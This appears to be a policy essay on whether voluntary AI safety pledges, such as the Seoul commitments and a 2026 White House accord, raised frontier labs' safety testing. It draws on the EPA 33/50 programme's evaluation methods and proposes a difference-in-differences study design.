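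Reviewers have their own incentives too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason not to press unwelcome questions about a company's motives, so someone other than the company should choose the questions.

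### Could official inquiries make the records public?

Courts and legislatures can demand documents that a company would never give a researcher, and the AI incidents of 2026 gave them reasons to do so. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports a California class action against OpenAI over the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Each side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Congressional committees can also compel companies to produce documents. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse expects new debates there about AI safety.

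The records about Seoul are still not likely to come out. A judge can keep documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before trial. Someone investigating a hack in July 2026 has little reason to request a budget from 2024. Even if released, OpenAI's files would reveal less about the pledge than those of Amazon, G42 or Naver, because OpenAI had published a framework before the summit.

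Leaked documents could also provide evidence. The New York Times saw internal emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, according to Duball. Similar emails from a late adopter in 2024 could be close to decisive. But leakers choose which documents to release, and a single email could be misleading about a decision that many people made.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The protection is meant for people who report dangers or violations, so it might not cover an employee who explained an old budget decision. U.S. government testing will probably add little to the public record either. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the voluntary reviews or say who took part.

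### How economists evaluated a pledge on toxic chemicals

Environmental economists have dealt with the same problem of self-selection. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join its 33/50 programme, a voluntary promise to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The goal was to cut total releases from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Total releases fell by more than half, but that did not prove that the programme worked, because some of the fall came before 1991 and the companies that joined might have been those already planning to pollute less.

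Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon tried to correct for this in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), a study of American chemical companies. They first estimated how likely each company was to join, based on characteristics such as its past releases. They then used this likelihood, instead of the company's actual decision, to explain its later releases, to try to remove the part of the decision that came from a company's private enthusiasm for cutting pollution. They concluded that the programme had reduced releases between 1991 and 1993.

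This kind of correction works only if something affects whether companies join but has no other effect on what they release. An invitation might qualify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of invited companies join, compared with 10% of similar companies that nobody invited. Releases then fall by 15% in the invited group and 10% in the other. The invitations raised membership by 50 percentage points and reduced releases by an extra 5 points, so the effect of joining is

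5 ÷ 0.50 = 10 percentage points

for each company that joined because of its invitation. The enthusiasts don't distort this result, provided both groups contain the same share of them. It would be wrong if the EPA had invited the companies that were about to clean up anyway, or if the invitation alone had frightened companies into polluting less.

In *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals from the 17 the programme covered, because the law already required companies to phase them out. Counting them would have credited the programme with reductions that the law required. After she also corrected for self-selection, she found no reduction from the programme in several industries, including chemicals. Research on the Seoul pledge could similarly overstate its effect by counting tests that the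 AI Act requires.

These studies depended on data that do not exist for AI. More than a thousand companies joined the 33/50 programme and thousands more were eligible, while only twenty signed at Seoul. American factories had to report how many pounds of each chemical they released every year, whether or not their companies joined, and this reporting began before the programme did. No register records how many capability tests each AI developer runs. Even with these data, economists reached different conclusions about 33/50, so a few more published frameworks are unlikely to settle how much effect the Seoul pledge had.

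### Two new pledges

It is too late to collect proper data from before Seoul, but two pledges from late 2026 offer another chance. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, lists its four commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and a board committee oversee the work.

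Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and does not prescribe a common auditor or testing method. But the companies have since agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December, after King Charles hosted AI leaders at his Scottish estate in September. They are much vaguer. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the ten principles include the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The companies' role is not entirely clear. The Straits Times reports that the principles were developed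 with them, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories.

| Company | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI | Signed | Named as signatories |
| Meta, xAI | Signed | Not named |
| Microsoft | Attended the meeting but did not sign | Named as a signatory |
| Amazon | Its founder attended but did not sign | Not named |

The second column follows Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The third follows LaCasse, whose list of companies may be incomplete.

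Amazon and Microsoft are useful comparisons because they resemble the six signatories in other ways. Both signed the Seoul pledge, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, develop their own models and are subject to much the same laws as the six. Researchers have no comparable pair of Western companies that didn't sign the Seoul pledge.

### A study that could start in December 2026

The study would count the working days testers spend examining each company's leading model before release, separately for cyber, biological and chemical risks. A company that runs no tests would score zero. Unlike a yes-or-no measure, this count could detect increases in testing at companies that already test. The EU code's figure of 20 business days provides a benchmark.

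The baseline should come from the last two models that each company released before September 2026. The accord's first deadline would be too late, because companies had started to react earlier. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Using two models instead of one would also show roughly whether testing was already rising faster at the companies that later signed.

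Researchers would have to ask companies for the number of days, because many model reports omit it. They should also save public documents now, because Wang and colleagues found, when scoring the 2023 White House commitments, that companies often removed documents from their websites or buried them several layers deep. Similar yes-or-no indicators for the accord's auditor and board committee could provide a second measure without the companies' cooperation.

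The follow-up would cover the first leading model that each company releases after 31 January 2027. A difference-in-differences calculation, which compares how much each group changed, would then give the estimate. Suppose testing time rises from 12 days to 22 at the signatories and from 10 to 15 at Amazon and Microsoft. The accord's estimated effect is

(22 − 12) − (15 − 10) = 5 days

The researchers should publish their predictions before they see any follow-up data. Tests for large-scale manipulation of people are a useful check on the EU code's influence, because the Seoul pledge does not name that risk.

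| Main cause | Six signatories | Amazon and Microsoft | Manipulation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Testing time rises after the accord | Little change | Little change |
| EU law | Rises | Rises about as much | Rise in both groups |
| Customers, investors and rivals | Rises, mostly for hacking, starting after the July 2026 hack | Rises about as much | Little change |

The Dumfries House Principles don't name any tests or set a deadline, so we would predict that signing them did not change how much companies test. If testing increased as much at companies that signed only these principles as at those that signed the Seoul pledge, general alarm about AI would be a better explanation than the wording of either pledge.

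The study's main weakness is that its comparison group contains only two companies, Amazon and Microsoft. If the accord had no effect, the chance that these two would show the smallest increases of the eight companies is 1 in 28, so that result would be fairly good evidence of an effect. But if just one signatory improved less than one of them, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the accord would be 1 in 14, which most statisticians would not accept. Adding companies such as Cohere or Mistral would enlarge the group, but they are less similar to the signatories.

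Microsoft is also an imperfect comparison. It published its own code of conduct for AI models in September 2026 and will use it to guide its work from 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. It hopes to be releasing state-of-the-art models by then. So its testing is likely to increase even without the accord, which would make the accord look less effective than it was. Amazon is then the only fairly clean comparison, though nobody knows why it did not sign.

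Other events will overlap with the study. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. The Act should affect both groups, so comparing them can help separate its effect from the accord's, which the dates alone can't do. Britain also wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The follow-up should end before companies start preparing for that agreement.

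The study would measure the effect of the White House accord, which might differ from that of the Seoul pledge. If the accord increased testing, that would show that a voluntary pledge without penalties can do so, but the accord is more specific about oversight than the Seoul pledge and followed a series of alarming incidents. If the accord had no effect, the Seoul pledge might still have had one, because far fewer companies were testing in May 2024, so more of them could have started.
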